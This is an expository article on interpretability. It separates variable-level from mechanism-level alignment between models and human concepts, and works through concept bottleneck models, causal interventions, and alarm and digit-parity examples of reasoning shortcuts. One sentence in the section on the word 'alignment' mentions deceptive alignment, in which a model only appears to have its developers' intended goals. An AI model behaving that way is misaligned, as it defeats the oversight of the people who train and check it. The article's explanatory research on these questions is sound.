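# Variable-Level and Mechanism-Level Alignment Between Models and Human Concepts

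## Concepts, mechanisms and the human account they are compared with

Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs. Part of this work is determining whether a model handles a problem the way a person does, which involves two kinds of alignment. A model has variable-level alignment with a person when the quantities inside it correspond to concepts the person already uses. It has mechanism-level alignment when its computation over those quantities agrees with the person's account of what affects what, or at least stays within the relations the person would allow. A model can have either kind without the other, which matters to anyone who has to inspect or correct it.

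De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the difference with an engineer monitoring an industrial system. A deep-learning model takes a sequence of temperature measurements and predicts whether the equipment will fail. The engineer thinks about the same danger in terms of overheating (the temperature passes a critical threshold), thermal stress (accumulated exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the wear this stress causes).

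Suppose one model represents temperature, thermal stress and degradation accurately, each as a separate variable, but relates them through a dense neural network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. The engineer can read off the current thermal stress and compare it with her own estimate, but she cannot see whether or how the stress has affected the degradation. Now suppose another model advances its state by a linear rule, z(t+1) = A·z(t), where z is a list of numbers and A is a fixed matrix. This rule is easy to examine, and it may satisfy a constraint the engineer cares about, for instance that a rise in one quantity never lowers another. But the entries of z are embeddings, numbers learned in training that don't stand for anything she would recognise, so she can confirm that raising one entry never lowers another without knowing what either entry represents.

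*Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (D'Elia, 2025), a doctoral research proposal, argues that equations over meaningless features explain little and that named concepts have limited value while the decision process stays opaque. This is probably too harsh on named concepts, because an engineer who spots a wrong stress reading has learned something useful even if she cannot trace its effect.

### Concepts and where to find them

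A neural network's internal representation of an input consists of the lists of numbers it computes, layer by layer, before it produces an answer. A concept is a variable that a given person understands and can name. Its values may be yes or no, as with overheating, or points on a scale, as with thermal stress. A mechanism is the relation by which some variables determine others. It may be a fixed function or a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome for each setting of the causes.

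A concept-based model has the concepts built in. Its concept encoder maps the raw input to concept values, and its inference layer computes the answer from those values. With X for the input, C for the concepts and Y for the answer, the design amounts to the factorisation

P(Y, C | X) = P(Y | C) · P(C | X),

in which the input can affect the answer only by way of the concepts. Koh and colleagues gave the idea its standard form, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. The engineer's version would turn temperatures into values for overheating, thermal stress and degradation, and then turn those values into a probability of failure. The inference layer is often a plain weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept counted towards the answer. If the encoder gets a concept wrong, an expert can overwrite it and let the inference layer recompute.

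Weights that people can read may still misrepresent how concepts relate to the answer. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the standard design treats every concept as a direct cause of the answer. If a model attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough", a reader could wrongly conclude that less coughing would mean less risk of cancer, even if the model detects both concepts correctly.

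An ordinary network has no variable labelled "thermal stress", so researchers usually look for the concept with a probe, a small classifier or regression that tries to predict it from the network's internal numbers, called activations. They run the network on examples where the stress is known, record the activations at some layer, fit the probe on part of these records and test it on the rest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers asked whether a layer's activations revealed syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. This work produced a rich catalogue of information that networks contain, but Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. Even if a probe recovers thermal stress, the network may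 not use it to predict a failure.

### Structural causal models and interventions

To compare a model's mechanisms with a person's, one needs a way to write both down. The standard notation is the structural causal model. It lists a set of variables and gives each one an assignment of the form

X_i ← f_i(Pa_i, N_i).

Here Pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i (its "parents"), f_i is the mechanism, and N_i is noise, which covers whatever influences the list leaves out. The engineer's account might look like this:

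- overheating(t) ← 1 if temperature(t) exceeds the threshold, otherwise 0
- stress(t) ← stress(t−1) + overheating(t)
- degradation(t) ← degradation(t−1) + f(stress(t), noise(t))

The arrows have a direction that an ordinary equation lacks, and interventions show it. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes this as deleting the variable's assignment, replacing the variable with the constant wherever it occurs, and otherwise leaving the other assignments unchanged. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(X_i ← x_i). If the engineer observes low stress, she can infer that the machine has probably run cool, but if she sets the stress to zero in her equations, the past temperatures stay the same and only the later degradation changes.

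The same operation works on a neural network, where it is far easier than in a machine hall. A researcher can overwrite an internal value mid-computation and observe the output. The engineer's claim that stress drives degradation in the equipment has the same form as the claim that a network's stress variable drives its degradation variable, but the first must be tested on the equipment and the second on the network.

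### Whose account, and an account of what

People differ in their concepts. Marconato and colleagues observe that a doctor may find the word "intraepithelial" essential to an explanation that a patient finds meaningless. They add that a concept label in a ready-made dataset can have a familiar name but a different meaning from the one the user has in mind. The same problem would also arise between people, such as two engineers with different thresholds for overheating.

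A person's concepts also don't have to be the causes that produced the data. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe. People use the concept of redness instead, which on Marconato and colleagues' account does not cause the apple's appearance but is useful to observers. Conversely, a colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some wavelengths that helped produce the image. A model could therefore represent the true causes of an image accurately without matching anyone's concepts.

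Facchini and Termine likewise argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that whether a system is opaque depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Vision neuroscientists can find a deep network more transparent than a set of symbolic rules, because the network shows how something built a little like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may learn as little from a decision tree as from a deep network.

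A human causal account is a person's statement of which concepts affect which others, and how. The same person can use the same words to describe the world, prescribe a decision rule or describe what a model does, and comparing the account with a model can give different results depending on which they mean.

Researchers planned to sort pneumonia patients by predicted risk so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. In their data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The statement that asthma lowers this risk is true as a description of a model that learned the pattern. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it is true of the world only if doctors treat asthmatics quickly and aggressively, as the doctors in the data had done. Using the statement to decide whom to send home is dangerous, because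 the asthmatics sent home would lose the care that had protected them.

So a doctor forecasting deaths under existing care agrees with the model about asthma, while one deciding which patients need a bed disagrees with the same model. In slides on a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern, Caruana (2022) says that the model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

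De Felice and colleagues (2025) distinguish causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is causally transparent to a user who can follow the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable when that structure is consistent with the phenomenon being modelled. Their example is a model that predicts whether a coloured digit is odd or even from two concepts, the number and the colour. The model is transparent because the user can see that its prediction depends on both concepts, but it is unreliable because colour has no bearing on whether a number is odd or even.

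### Why correct answers settle neither question

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a model can match a phenomenon on every possible input without sharing its internal structure. Two models can compute exactly the same answers, one through a structure like the phenomenon's own and the other through a different structure, and no comparison of their outputs can distinguish them.

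In the engineer's case, networks that give the same verdicts could differ in both kinds of alignment. One network could compute stress, then degradation, then the chance of failure. Another could store an enormous table that pairs temperature sequences with verdicts, with no variable for stress. A third could use the same table but also compute stress on a side branch that never reaches the output, so a probe would find the concept even though the network doesn't use it to produce its verdicts.

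Oh and Jin recount a 2021 experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, partly by relying on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected patient's image and an uninfected patient's image, the predictions shifted much more than when they swapped equally large patches chosen at random. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks had learned to use features of the source as a proxy for the disease. At new hospitals, where those features no longer tracked the disease, the networks lost about half their performance.

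Further testing exposes such a proxy only if the proxy fails in some test case. Oh and Jin suggest that a patient's posture during imaging might track the diagnosis in every population that researchers can reach. A model that relies on posture would then get the same test results as one that relies on pathology. A patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the two models, but by assumption no such patient appears. Someone has to create the case, for example by adding the pathology to an image while holding the posture fixed. This intervention requires a prior view of what counts as pathology and what counts as posture, which accuracy figures cannot provide.

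A model can agree with a human account only at the level of detail the person gave. For example, an account in which stress causes degradation specifies which parts exist and how they connect, but not how a network should carry out each step. Oh and Jin note that even a model forced to have the right parts can implement them through mechanisms quite unlike those of the phenomenon.

### The word "alignment" and the origins of the distinction

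In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value. Barez and colleagues use the word in that sense when they warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model merely appears to have the goals its developers intended. Correspondence with human concepts and reasoning is a separate property. A model could share all of an engineer's concepts and rules and still help a saboteur, and a harmless model could compute in ways that no human would recognise.

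The distinction between variables and mechanisms grew partly out of philosophical work on opacity. Facchini and Termine separated access opacity, the difficulty of understanding how a system is built and runs, from semantic opacity, the difficulty of giving meaning to what it has learned. They divided semantic opacity into content opacity, which concerns the information a model stores, and inferential opacity, which concerns the steps by which it manipulates that information. This second division reads like an early form of the distinction between variables and mechanisms.

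De Felice and colleagues (2026) keep the outer division as one between structural and semantic opacity, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between variable-level and mechanism-level alignment. Someone who can write down every operation in a network and follow how its parts interact has overcome structural opacity, but she may still find neither her concepts nor her causal reasoning in the network. What D'Elia calls mechanistic opacity, the difficulty of detailing how a model's components interact, is also structural, despite its name.

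Work on concept bottleneck models and causal abstraction also contributed. Concept bottleneck models build named variables into a network, which raised the question of whether the relations among those variables were right too. Causal abstraction is a relation in which interventions on a detailed system have the same effects, after translation, as interventions on a simpler causal model. Marconato and colleagues connected it with the interpretability of learned concepts in 2023. In 2026, De Felice and colleagues treated the alignment of variables and the alignment of mechanisms as separate requirements, and asked researchers who propose new models to state which of the two a model guarantees and how.

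## Definitions: when a model's variables match and when its mechanisms match

### When a variable can take a concept's name

Marconato and colleagues base their definition of variable-level alignment on name transfer. They imagine a person who has one knob for each of her concepts and a display of the model's variables. She turns the knobs and names the variables according to how they respond. For example, an engineer who wants to know which of a network's internal variables tracks temperature could heat the equipment and watch which ones change. If one variable responds in a way she can follow, she can label it "temperature".

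Write H_1, …, H_n for the person's concepts and M_j for a model variable that she is supposed to be able to read. Under their Definition 6, the model's variables are aligned with her concepts if each has the form

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j).

Here π(j) is the index of the one concept that M_j stands for, μ_j is the function that turns the concept's value into the variable's value, and N_j is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

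- D1: every concept has at least one model variable, and M_j stays the same as long as its own concept does, even when someone forces the other concepts to change.
- D2: averaged over the noise, M_j always rises or always falls as its concept increases.

Marconato and colleagues first state the definition for the factors that generate the data, then point out that it applies equally well to a person's own concepts. In the journal version, they explain that the noise term allows for variation in how the model learned the concept. More than one variable can take the same name, as when one holds the temperature in Celsius and another holds it in Fahrenheit.

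D1 rules out blends. If a variable moves when the machine heats up and also when the air gets damp, the engineer has no single word for it. Researchers already had a name for this property, disentanglement, and a way to measure departures from it. They fix concept i at some value, force the remaining concepts to whatever values disturb M_j most, and record how far the distribution of M_j shifts. Averaged over the values of concept i, the shift is

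E_{h_i} [ max_{h_−i} d( p(M_j | do(h_i)), p(M_j | do(h_i, h_−i)) ) ],

where d is a distance between distributions and h_−i stands for the values of all the other concepts. A representation is disentangled if, for every M_j, this quantity is zero for at least one concept. Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 and disentanglement are equivalent.

Disentanglement alone is not enough, because it puts no limit on how a variable encodes its concept. Suppose the engineer sorts temperatures into five levels, and the model's variable takes the values 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3 for levels one to five. Only temperature affects the variable, so D1 holds. But a rise from 2 to 3 means the machine has got hotter, while a rise from 3 to 4 means it has gone from the hottest level to the coldest. A variable could even take the same value at several temperatures and still satisfy D1. D2 excludes both cases. For a yes-or-no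 concept, D2 excludes only constant functions, since any other function of two values either keeps their order or reverses it.

The definition for single variables is too strict for some representations that people handle easily. A person may describe where an object sits in an image by its horizontal and vertical position, while a model uses distance and angle from the centre. Each of the model's two numbers depends on both of the person's, which violates D1. Marconato and colleagues therefore also define the match for blocks of variables. Variables may mix within a block but not between blocks, and D2 is replaced by the condition that the person can work through the translation in their head and that it is reversible on average. Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies to find out which translations qualify, since this depends on the person. They expect problems with a block that combines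 nose shape with the colour of the sky.

They recommend measuring D1 and D2 separately. Intervening on each concept shows which variables respond to it, and a rank correlation can then show whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the model's variables. A quicker method is to fit a linear regression from the model's variables to the concepts and check that each variable predicts at most one concept. A good fit establishes both conditions, but this method misses variables that have a nonlinear relationship with a concept. None of these measures suits concepts that influence one another, such as overheating and thermal stress.

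### Equality and same direction

De Felice and colleagues (2026) define the match for models that process readings over time, and they require equality. Let x_≤t be the readings up to time t. For a concept that describes the present, such as overheating, the encoder's variable U_t must satisfy

P(U_t = C_t | x_≤t) = 1.

For a concept that the engineer wants to forecast, such as thermal stress, the variable Z that the model carries forward must satisfy

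P(Z_{t+1} = C_{t+1} | x_≤t) = 1.

The second condition has no counterpart in a model that classifies single images. De Felice and colleagues warn that without it, the match could decay exponentially as the model steps forward in time. Ideally, the variable and the concept would coincide on every possible course of events, but nobody can check that, so the definition covers only the readings that actually occurred.

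Strict equality fails when a variable is in Fahrenheit and the engineer thinks in Celsius. De Felice and colleagues allow for this with a translation function τ, so the condition becomes τ(Z_t) = C_t, but they don't say how complicated τ may be. Their definition assumes that the readings so far determine the concept, so with no limit on τ, the raw temperature readings would count as aligned with thermal stress because τ could compute the stress from them. A usable version needs D2 or some other limit on the translation.

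A weaker condition comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a framework that derives requirements for interpretable models from assumptions about their users. Each word w has a score c_w^h(z), the degree to which person h thinks the word applies to object z, and the model has its own score c_w(z). Any change g to the object that raises the person's score must raise the model's:

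c_w^h(g·z) > c_w^h(z) implies c_w(g·z) > c_w(z).

The size of the rise doesn't matter, because people's units are arbitrary too. In practice, one can take pairs of objects and check that the model ranks them as the person does.

The table applies these conditions to five variables that a model might have.

| Model variable | D1 | D1 and D2 | Equality | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in the engineer's own units | yes | yes | yes | yes |
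| Temperature in Fahrenheit, when she uses Celsius | yes | yes | after translation | yes |
| "Coolness", the temperature with its sign reversed | yes | yes | after translation | no |
| Temperature with its values shuffled one-to-one | yes | no | after translation | no |
| Overheating score of 0.1 or 0.2 for "no" and 0.8 or 0.9 for "yes", with humidity deciding which | no | no | after translation | yes |

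The overheating score ranks every overheated machine above every cool one, but the same-direction condition does not restrict how the score orders machines that the engineer ranks equally. A variable labelled "overheating" can therefore also encode humidity. This is a case of leakage, where a concept variable contains information beyond the concept it is named after. If the score can only be yes or no, it must match the engineer's judgment exactly.

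Barbiero and colleagues also tested the condition on existing models. They took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies with increasing amounts of red, and checked whether three vision-language models, which take both images and text, could rank the copies by redness. For CLIP, they compared each image with the word "red". They asked Moondream2 and Qwen2 which of two images was redder. All three models' rankings departed significantly from the true order, and Moondream2 and Qwen2 could change their answers when the images were swapped. The researchers then used Moondream2's internal representation of the images to match each test image to the nearest in a series of ordered examples, and recovered the ranking perfectly. Moondream2 therefore represented redness internally but probably lost that information before producing its answer. A claim about variable-level alignment has to specify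 whether it concerns an internal variable or the concept value the model reports.

### When a mechanism counts as matching

A person rarely knows the exact equation that connects her concepts. The engineer may be certain that more stress never reduces degradation and have no idea how fast degradation grows. De Felice and colleagues (2026) therefore define mechanism-level alignment as membership in a set. Let P(V_out | V_in) be the relation by which the model computes some variables from others, and let ℳ^h be the set of relations that person h accepts. The mechanism is aligned if

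P(V_out | V_in) ∈ ℳ^h.

The set of relations a person accepts might contain a single physical law, or every relation with some general property, such as the output never falling as the input rises. A model has to agree exactly with the person's account if the set contains only one relation, while every model passes if the person accepts any relation. So readers learn little from a claim that a model's mechanism matches until someone specifies the set.

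People can also have quite different reasons for accepting a relation. The engineer may accept it because she thinks it is true of the equipment, or because it is simple enough for her to follow. The second reason is the basis of a condition in Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*: the model must belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs and an output that is likely when exactly one of them is 1:

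P(Y = 1) = σ(α(x_1 + x_2 − 2x_1x_2) + β),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A student who can reason only about weighted sums would need σ(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b). To agree with the model when at most one input is 1, she must set b = β and w_1 = w_2 = α. When both inputs are 1 her formula then has 2α + β inside σ, and the model has β. A researcher who can also handle a function with a kink adds the term −2α·max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), which takes effect only when both inputs are 1, and reproduces the model exactly. The same model therefore satisfies the condition for the researcher and fails it for the student.

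*The Standard Interpretable Model* contains a way to test for membership in such a class without writing out every function in it. For linear functions, the test is that the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)].

The function f(c) = c passes. For f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + δ², so the two sides differ by δ² and the function fails. For smooth functions, the test amounts to checking that the second derivative is zero. Other classes have their own tests. For example, a function does not depend on concept j if its output stays the same whenever j shifts.

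A model that is easy to follow can still be wrong. Suppose a model computes the risk of failure as

risk = 0.4 − 0.2·overheating + 0.05·stress.

This model passes the averaging test, as it would with any other coefficients. In the engineer's account, overheating makes failure more likely by adding to stress. In the model, changing overheating from 0 to 1 lowers the risk by 0.2, and the unit of stress it adds raises the risk by only 0.05. The model is linear, but it has the effect of overheating backwards, with a net decrease in risk of 0.15. A model in which risk climbs slowly at first and then steeply as heat damage accumulates could be consistent with everything the engineer believes and still fail the linearity test.

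Under the definition of De Felice and colleagues, whether the backwards model passes depends on which set of functions the engineer picks. The set of all linear functions includes it, but the set of functions in which risk never falls when overheating rises does not. An auditor who reports only that the model is linear and therefore interpretable leaves out what the engineer probably most wanted to know, which is whether the model's predicted risk rises or falls with overheating.

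A mismatch can also be the engineer's own mistake. De Felice and colleagues (2025) design concept-based models whose concepts follow a model of real-world causal mechanisms, and that causal model may be correct where the engineer's account is wrong.

### Interventions with matching effects

Membership in a class leaves room for many functions that give different answers. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a stricter criterion, on which the model and the person must reach the same result from the same input. If m is the model's function, h is the person's own way of working out the answer and τ translates the model's terms into hers, then

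τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In their example, a model receives two features of an object, which a person translates as "is a one" and "is red", and gives an output that she translates as "is even". She can run the model and translate its output, or translate the features and work out for herself whether the number is even. Both methods should give the same answer.

This criterion compares final results and leaves open how the model got there. Marconato and colleagues go further, in a definition that requires a causal model of each side: one for the person's concepts H and one for the machine's variables M. Let β be an aligned translation from H to M, with blocks of variables allowed. Take an intervention that sets some of the person's concepts to values h, and let m be the translation of those values. The two causal models match if, for every such intervention,

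β applied to p(H | do(H_I ← h)) = p(M | do(M_J ← m)).

On the left, the person intervenes in her own account, works out the consequences there and translates the outcome. On the right, she translates the intervention and applies it inside the machine, whose mechanisms then produce the outcome. Marconato and colleagues present this as a form of causal abstraction, but add to the general theory the requirement that the person be able to follow the translation.

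Their Example 3 shows how a model can fail this condition even when its variables are accurate. Let H_1 be the temperature of a piece of metal and H_2 its colour, and suppose that M_1 and M_2 track them without error. The person's account of the world has an arrow from temperature to colour, because hot metal glows, but the machine's causal model has no arrow between M_1 and M_2.

If the person changes a grey bar's temperature from 20 °C to 900 °C, the bar glows red in her account, which translates into M_1 = 900 and M_2 = red. If she instead sets M_1 to 900 inside the machine, M_2 stays grey. The two results differ, so the condition fails.

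Nobody would discover this by showing the model pictures. If someone heats a real bar and photographs it, M_2 will correctly be red even though the model lacks a link between the two variables, because the heat changed the photograph and the model computed both variables from it.

Many concept-based models are in the same position as the metal example. De Felice and colleagues (2026) note that such models traditionally treat the concepts as independent of one another given the input:

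P(C | X) = P(C_1 | X) · P(C_2 | X) · … · P(C_k | X).

With this design, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even if the person strongly believes they are connected. Newer designs arrange the concepts in a graph and compute some of them from others, so a correction can spread. Whether it spreads as the person expects depends on the graph's arrows and the functions attached to them.

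Marconato and colleagues also argue that someone who knows that heat changes the colour of metal would not call a variable "temperature" if it lacked a similar effect on the colour variable. If so, part of the mechanism belongs to the meaning of the concept, and variables and mechanisms are not so neatly separate. But in their own example, M_2 does change with M_1 whenever the change comes from the image, and a person needs nothing more to read the temperature correctly. The name would mislead her only if she edited M_1 and expected M_2 to change as well. It seems better to keep the name and say that the variable is right but a link is missing.

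### Dependence on the reported concepts

A model could have the right variables, connect them to the answer in an acceptable way and still let something else influence the answer. Excluding this takes a third condition, dependence on concepts: the answer can change only when a reported concept changes. If c(z) is the list of concept values for input z and f(z) is the answer, then

c(z) = c(z′) implies f(z) = f(z′).

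*The Standard Interpretable Model* gives the example of a model that recognises apples by their roundness. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its roundness, so the model must give the same answer for both views. A local version of this test checks whether small input changes that leave every concept unchanged also leave the output unchanged. The score ranges from 0, when this condition holds, to 1, when the output varies only in directions that don't affect the concepts. A low score is less informative when there are very many concepts. If there are as many independent concepts as input dimensions, every small input change alters some concept, so no model can fail the test.

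Barbiero and colleagues use apples to show that an acceptable mechanism doesn't guarantee that a model's answer depends only on the concepts. Suppose roundness is a concept and colour is not. The model may relate roundness to its answer by one straight line for red apples and another for green ones. Each line passes the linearity test, which holds everything except the concepts fixed. But two equally round apples of different colours can get different answers, and no reported concept explains why.

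They observed the same combination in a language model. They trained several small models on a corpus of simple stories, with 623 concepts and a linear layer from the concepts to the next word. When a model had to predict through the concepts alone, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Adding an unrestricted side channel closed most of the gap. The model with the side channel detected the concepts accurately, slightly better than the one without it, and its route from concepts to words was still linear. But when the researchers changed its concept values by hand, the average effect on the next word was only about a third as large as in the model without the side channel. Most of the influence had moved to the side channel.

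If a person adds "and nothing else matters" to her account, a mechanism has to satisfy dependence to match it. The membership definition doesn't include that clause by default. P(V_out | V_in) is a relation between named variables, and it can look right on average while an unnamed variable shifts individual answers up or down.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* has a statistical version of the condition: once the concepts are known, no feature of the input may carry further information about the answer,

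I(Y; X_j | C) = 0 for every feature X_j outside C,

where I measures shared information. This is slightly weaker if one checks it only on existing data. A side channel might carry a signal that the concepts happen to determine in every recorded case, so that it adds no information there, and yet the answer would change if someone altered the signal by itself.

The condition also makes it possible to check the inference layer completely. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible values, too many to compare a model with a person on every one. If the answer depends only on K yes-or-no concepts, 2^K cases cover everything the inference layer can do, though the encoder still needs a separate check.

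### Four alarm models

With two concepts there are four cases, few enough to lay out in full. Suppose an operator wants an alarm when the pressure in a pipe is low (L = 1) and the relief valve is not open (V = 0). Her account prescribes a decision rule:

alarm = 1 if L = 1 and V = 0, otherwise alarm = 0.

Low pressure with an open valve (L = V = 1) never occurs in the training data. The table compares four models, each with an encoder that fills slots labelled L and V and an inference layer that computes the alarm from those slots. States have the form (L, V), and a mechanism matches only if it agrees exactly with the operator's rule.

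| Model | Slots for true states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Rule applied to the slots | Answers right | L right | V right | Variables match | Mechanism matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | alarm if L = 1 and V = 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | alarm if L = 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes | no |
| 3 | (0,0), (0,0), (1,0), (0,0) | alarm if L = 1 and V = 0 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no | yes |
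| 4 | (0,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,0) | alarm if V = 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no | no |

All four models answer correctly on the three states in the training data. In the missing state, where the pressure is low and the valve is open, only Model 2 raises a false alarm. Models 1, 3 and 4 give the same answers in all four states, so the operator has to inspect their internal workings to tell them apart.

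Model 2 fails here because the operator requires her exact rule. If she required only that a drop in pressure never switch the alarm off and that opening the valve never switch it on, Model 2 would pass, since it ignores the valve. A linearity test would be worse. It would accept Model 2, whose incorrect rule, alarm = L, is linear, and reject the model with the correct rule, alarm = L − L·V, which is nonlinear because it contains a product. If the test also allowed a cutoff on a weighted sum, such as an alarm whenever L − V exceeds 0.5, both models would pass.

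Model 3 applies the right rule to the wrong concepts. Its L slot is 1 only when the pressure is low and the valve is closed, so it responds to both concepts and violates D1. Its V slot is always 0, which violates D2. An inspector who checked only the L slot against the training data would find no errors, because that slot is wrong only in the state missing from the data. The V slot is wrong in one of the three training states.

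Model 3's encoder never sets the valve slot V to 1, so replacing the model's rule with "alarm if L = 1" would not change any of its answers. The mechanism matches only in the sense that the inference layer would respond correctly to slot values that the encoder doesn't produce. The difference between the two rules becomes visible when someone corrects a slot by hand.

In Model 4, the encoder computes the answer and writes it into the V slot, and the inference layer copies it. According to the labels, the rule is to raise the alarm when the valve is open, which is nearly the reverse of what the operator wants. Under D2, she could read the V slot backwards, as "valve closed", and it would be right in three of the four states instead of one. The slot would still fail D1, because it changes with the pressure when the valve is closed. Swapping the two labels would give Model 4 the encoder of Model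 3 and the rule of Model 2.

All four models satisfy dependence on concepts, since the alarm can change only when a slot changes. Model 4 satisfies it with one slot that is always 0 and another that holds the finished answer. It also passes the test of reaching the operator's result from every input, if we take the true state of the pipe as the input and the final alarm as the result. Barbiero and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on symmetries, accept that being able to predict a model's output is necessary for interpretability but not enough.

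## Theory: what correct answers, correct concepts or a correct rule can guarantee

Three of the four alarm models answered correctly in every state, but only one had both the right concepts and the right rule. Training on answers alone could have produced any of the three. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) work out when training can produce only a model with the right concepts and the right rule.

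### A model as two functions

Suppose every input has true concept values g = (g_1, …, g_k), and a true rule β* turns those values into the correct answer. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a concept-based model by two functions of its own:

- α, the concept map, takes the true concept values to the values the model reports. It averages the encoder's output over all inputs with the same true values, so that details such as handwriting drop out.
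- β, the inference layer, takes reported values to an answer.

For an input with true concepts g, the model outputs β(α(g)). In the ideal model, α = id (the identity function) and β = β*.

Demanding exactly this pair would be too strict. Nobody needs the concepts in a particular order, and a model trained without concept labels has no way to know which symbol a person uses for which value. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if

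α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ relabels the values of each concept one-to-one. The inference layer undoes the relabelling, then the reordering, and then applies the true rule. A model of this kind answers correctly on every combination of concepts, including those missing from its training data.

Relabelling does no harm as long as the encoder and the inference layer use the same labels. The operator's rule, for example, raises the alarm when the pressure is low (L = 1) and the valve is not open (V = 0). An encoder might instead use 1 in the second slot for a closed valve, so that α(L, V) = (L, 1 − V). If the inference layer raises the alarm when both slots are 1, the model has the intended semantics. If it keeps the operator's formula, which requires a 0 in the second slot, it raises the alarm when the pressure is low and the valve is open,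 but not when it is closed.

The intended semantics is weaker than variable-level alignment in one respect, because it allows ψ to be any one-to-one relabelling. A temperature variable with its five levels shuffled would satisfy it, although a person could not read the variable without a conversion table. The theory also assumes that one set of concepts produced the data. If the engineer uses a different threshold for overheating, a guarantee about the true concepts does not apply to her concept.

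### How a model with perfect training answers can fail

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. In the standard example, a model sees images of two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd. Suppose the training set contains every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. Each model in the table answers every training pair correctly.

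| What is wrong | Concept map | Rule | Answer for 2 followed by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts | reports 0 for any even digit and 1 for any odd digit | is the sum odd? | odd (right) |
| The rule | reports both digits correctly | "odd" only if the first digit is odd and the second even | even (wrong) |
| Both | reports 0 for any even digit and 1 for any odd digit | first value minus second value | −1 (wrong) |

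Bortolotti and colleagues use the model with both faults as an example and point out that its concepts and rule are much simpler than the true ones.

The model with only the wrong concepts never gives a wrong answer in this task. Its fault appears when someone uses its concepts for another task, such as adding the digits up. Researchers first studied this failure in models whose designers supply the rule, and called it a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and gives a driving example. A car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, so a model that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency, so one that uses the same encoder then drives on even when there are people in the road.

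### Counting the shortcuts

For a task with finitely many concept values, one can count the shortcuts before training anything. Bortolotti and colleagues count pairs of functions that commit to a single output for each input:

number of joint shortcuts = (pairs with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − (pairs with the intended semantics).

When the rule is supplied, β = β* and only α varies, so the count is the number of concept maps that give correct answers, minus one for the correct map.

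In one example task, the answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) share an answer, so the encoder can report each of them as either one, which gives 2² possibilities. The same is true of (0,1) and (1,0), so there are 2² × 2² = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In their review, Marconato and colleagues explain that, in general, an answer shared by M combinations multiplies the number of maps by M^M. If the encoder has to read each bit separately with the same function, the only shortcut left is the one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

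For the parity of a sum of digits from 0 to 4, the February 2025 version of the paper by Bortolotti and colleagues reports 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned. A count by hand shows that these figures are actually for the four digits 0 to 3.

With the rule fixed and an encoder that reads both digits with the same function, every sum keeps its parity if the function preserves the parity of every digit or reverses the parity of every digit. Either way, each of the four digits has two possible readings, which gives 2⁴ = 16 functions in each case and 32 in all. The published figure is 64, which fits an encoder that may also swap the two positions. One of the 64 maps is correct, and the paper's appendix lists the other 63 as shortcuts.

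If the model also learns the rule, the rule is a table of 4 × 4 = 16 cells, each holding "odd" or "even". The encoder may merge digits of the same parity, but never an even digit with an odd one.

- An encoder that merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 needs two symbols, and there are 12 ways to choose them. It only ever uses four cells of the table. The other 12 can hold anything, so 2¹² = 4,096 tables work, and this makes 49,152 pairs.
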